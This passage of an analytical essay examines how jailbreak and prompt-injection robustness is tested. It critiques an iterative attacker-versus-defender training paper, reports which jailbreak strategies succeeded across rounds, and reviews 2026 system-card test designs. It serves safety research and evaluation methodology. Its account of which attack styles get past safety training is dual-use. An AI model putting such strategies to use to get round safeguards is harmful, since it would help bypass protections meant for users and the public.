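Nasr and colleagues draw a lesson from image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks failed against adaptive ones. Generating new attacks against the current model throughout training did help, but only against the kinds of attack used in training. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* applies a version of this approach to jailbreaks. The attacker is the model described earlier, which started from the ideas in ten published jailbreak papers, and the defender is a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers.

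In each round, the attacker studies its failures, proposes new strategies and trains on the ones that worked. The defender then trains on the successful prompts, paired with refusals. The researchers ran two rounds using requests from a public safety dataset. They tested on 100 requests that neither side had trained on, drawn from the same dataset. They gave the attacker eight attempts at each request and counted it as broken if any attempt succeeded.

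| Attacker | Defender | Requests broken, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against the original model | Original model | 73 |
| The same attacker | After one round of training | 4 |
| Retrained against that defender | After one round of training | 9 |
| The same retrained attacker | After two rounds of training | 7 |

The paper calls all of these attacks unseen. But in the second and fourth rows, the defender had just trained on prompts from the same attacker that tested it, so only the requests were new. The fall from 73 to 4 is therefore a strong result for new requests from a familiar attacker, which is the kind of transfer that WildJailbreak's own test measures.

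The third row is more informative, because the attacker had changed since the defender last trained. It still broke only 9 requests. The retrained attacker broke 60 of the 100 against a different hardened model, so it had not simply become worse. But it was developed from an attacker that the defender had already trained against, and eight attempts are few by the standards of Nasr and colleagues. The change from 9 to 7 requests in the last row could easily be chance.

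The successful strategies shifted between rounds. Fiction and role-play made up about a quarter of them against the original model but less than 5% against the defender after one round, when technical wording and indirect questions became the most common. The defender had become better at resisting the most obvious strategy, and the attacker had less success with others.

To get evidence from outside the loop, the researchers ran five attacks that were not in the ten papers. Four of them had succeeded less than 4% of the time against the original model, so there was almost no room for improvement. The fifth attack's success rate fell from 100% to 38%. However, the 100% comes from a rule-based check, and a language model judged most of the same responses safe, so some of the improvement may be in how the refusals are worded.

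Two other choices limit what the scheme can show about held-out attacks. Llama Guard 3 and a Qwen model decided which attacks succeeded, both for the training data and for the scores in the table. The researchers also trained the defender on XSTest to prevent needless refusals, so XSTest can no longer measure them.

The defender learned to refuse without reasoning, so the results show that answer-only training can hold up against a retrained attacker, at least on a small scale. To compare the two kinds of training, researchers could run the same loop twice from the same starting model, once with a reasoning defender and once with an answer-only defender. They would record how often each round's attacks succeed before the defender trains on them, so every score would come from attacks newer than the defence. A second attacker that never contributes training data would provide the independent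 source that this experiment lacked.

### How laboratories describe their own tests in 2026

OpenAI now runs a similar test. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes two kinds of jailbreak test on the model without the extra classifiers that protect the public product. In the first, attacker models wrote a fixed set of prompts about biological, violent and cybersecurity risks. Half of the prompts came from a "held-out attacker", which OpenAI defines as one it did not use to generate training data.

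This definition states how the attack is new, which most of the papers discussed above don't do. It also allows a comparison between attackers. If Astra refused the familiar attacker's prompts far more often than the held-out attacker's, much of its robustness would be specific to the attackers it trained against. Similar refusal rates would be evidence that its robustness transfers between attackers, provided the two sets of prompts are equally difficult.

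Comparing Astra with its predecessors on these prompts is less informative because the attackers had instructions to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI notes that lower scores for those models are expected. A new model that was no more robust overall but had different weaknesses would also score better on prompts chosen to defeat the old one.

The second test uses attackers that hold a conversation with the model and adjust to its answers. The attackers get $n$ attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. OpenAI describes these attackers as held out and "quite different from the attackers used for training", and treats Astra's improvement over earlier models as promising evidence that robustness generalises. This is the only design in this section that combines an adaptive attacker with a stated separation from the training data.

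The description of the two tests omits whether the harmful requests were also new, or only the attackers. It also leaves out how the held-out attackers differ from the others, which could be in their base model, their tactics or just a separate training run. The model that graded the responses is not identified, and neither is its role in training. Without an answer-only version of Astra for comparison, the results also cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of the rest of its safety training.

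For prompt injection, OpenAI trained Astra against attacks from its automated attacker, GPT-Red, and also used GPT-Red in its internal evaluations. On injections hidden in outside material, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. This is good evidence of resistance to GPT-Red but weaker evidence of resistance to other attackers. OpenAI also had Gray Swan, an outside security company, run its own tests.

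A held-out attack does not stay held out for long in this kind of development. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same model describes regression tests, which repeat jailbreaks from earlier testing to check that they no longer work. These tests are useful, but they are almost the opposite of a held-out test, because the developer has had the chance to fix exactly those attacks. In an account of Astra's development, OpenAI adds that it had improved GPT-5.6's safeguards to cover jailbreaks that automated testing had found. An attacker held out for one model can therefore shape the defences of the next, so a claim that an attacker is held out needs to name the model version.

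Anthropic put more weight on keeping tests current in its 2026 cards. In the February card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) mentions new, harder safeguard tests. For the later Claude Sonnet 5, it reports updating its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with changes in adversaries' behavior. A recent test is less likely to have leaked into training data, and a harder one leaves more room for models' scores to differ. Whether either is held out still depends on what the developer trained on.

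Laboratories have good reason to keep their test prompts private, since publishing them would help attackers and put the prompts into future training data. They could still describe how each test was kept separate from training without releasing any prompts. In the model's card, they could state whether each test's requests, attacker and grader were used in training, and when the developer last used the test's results to change the model.
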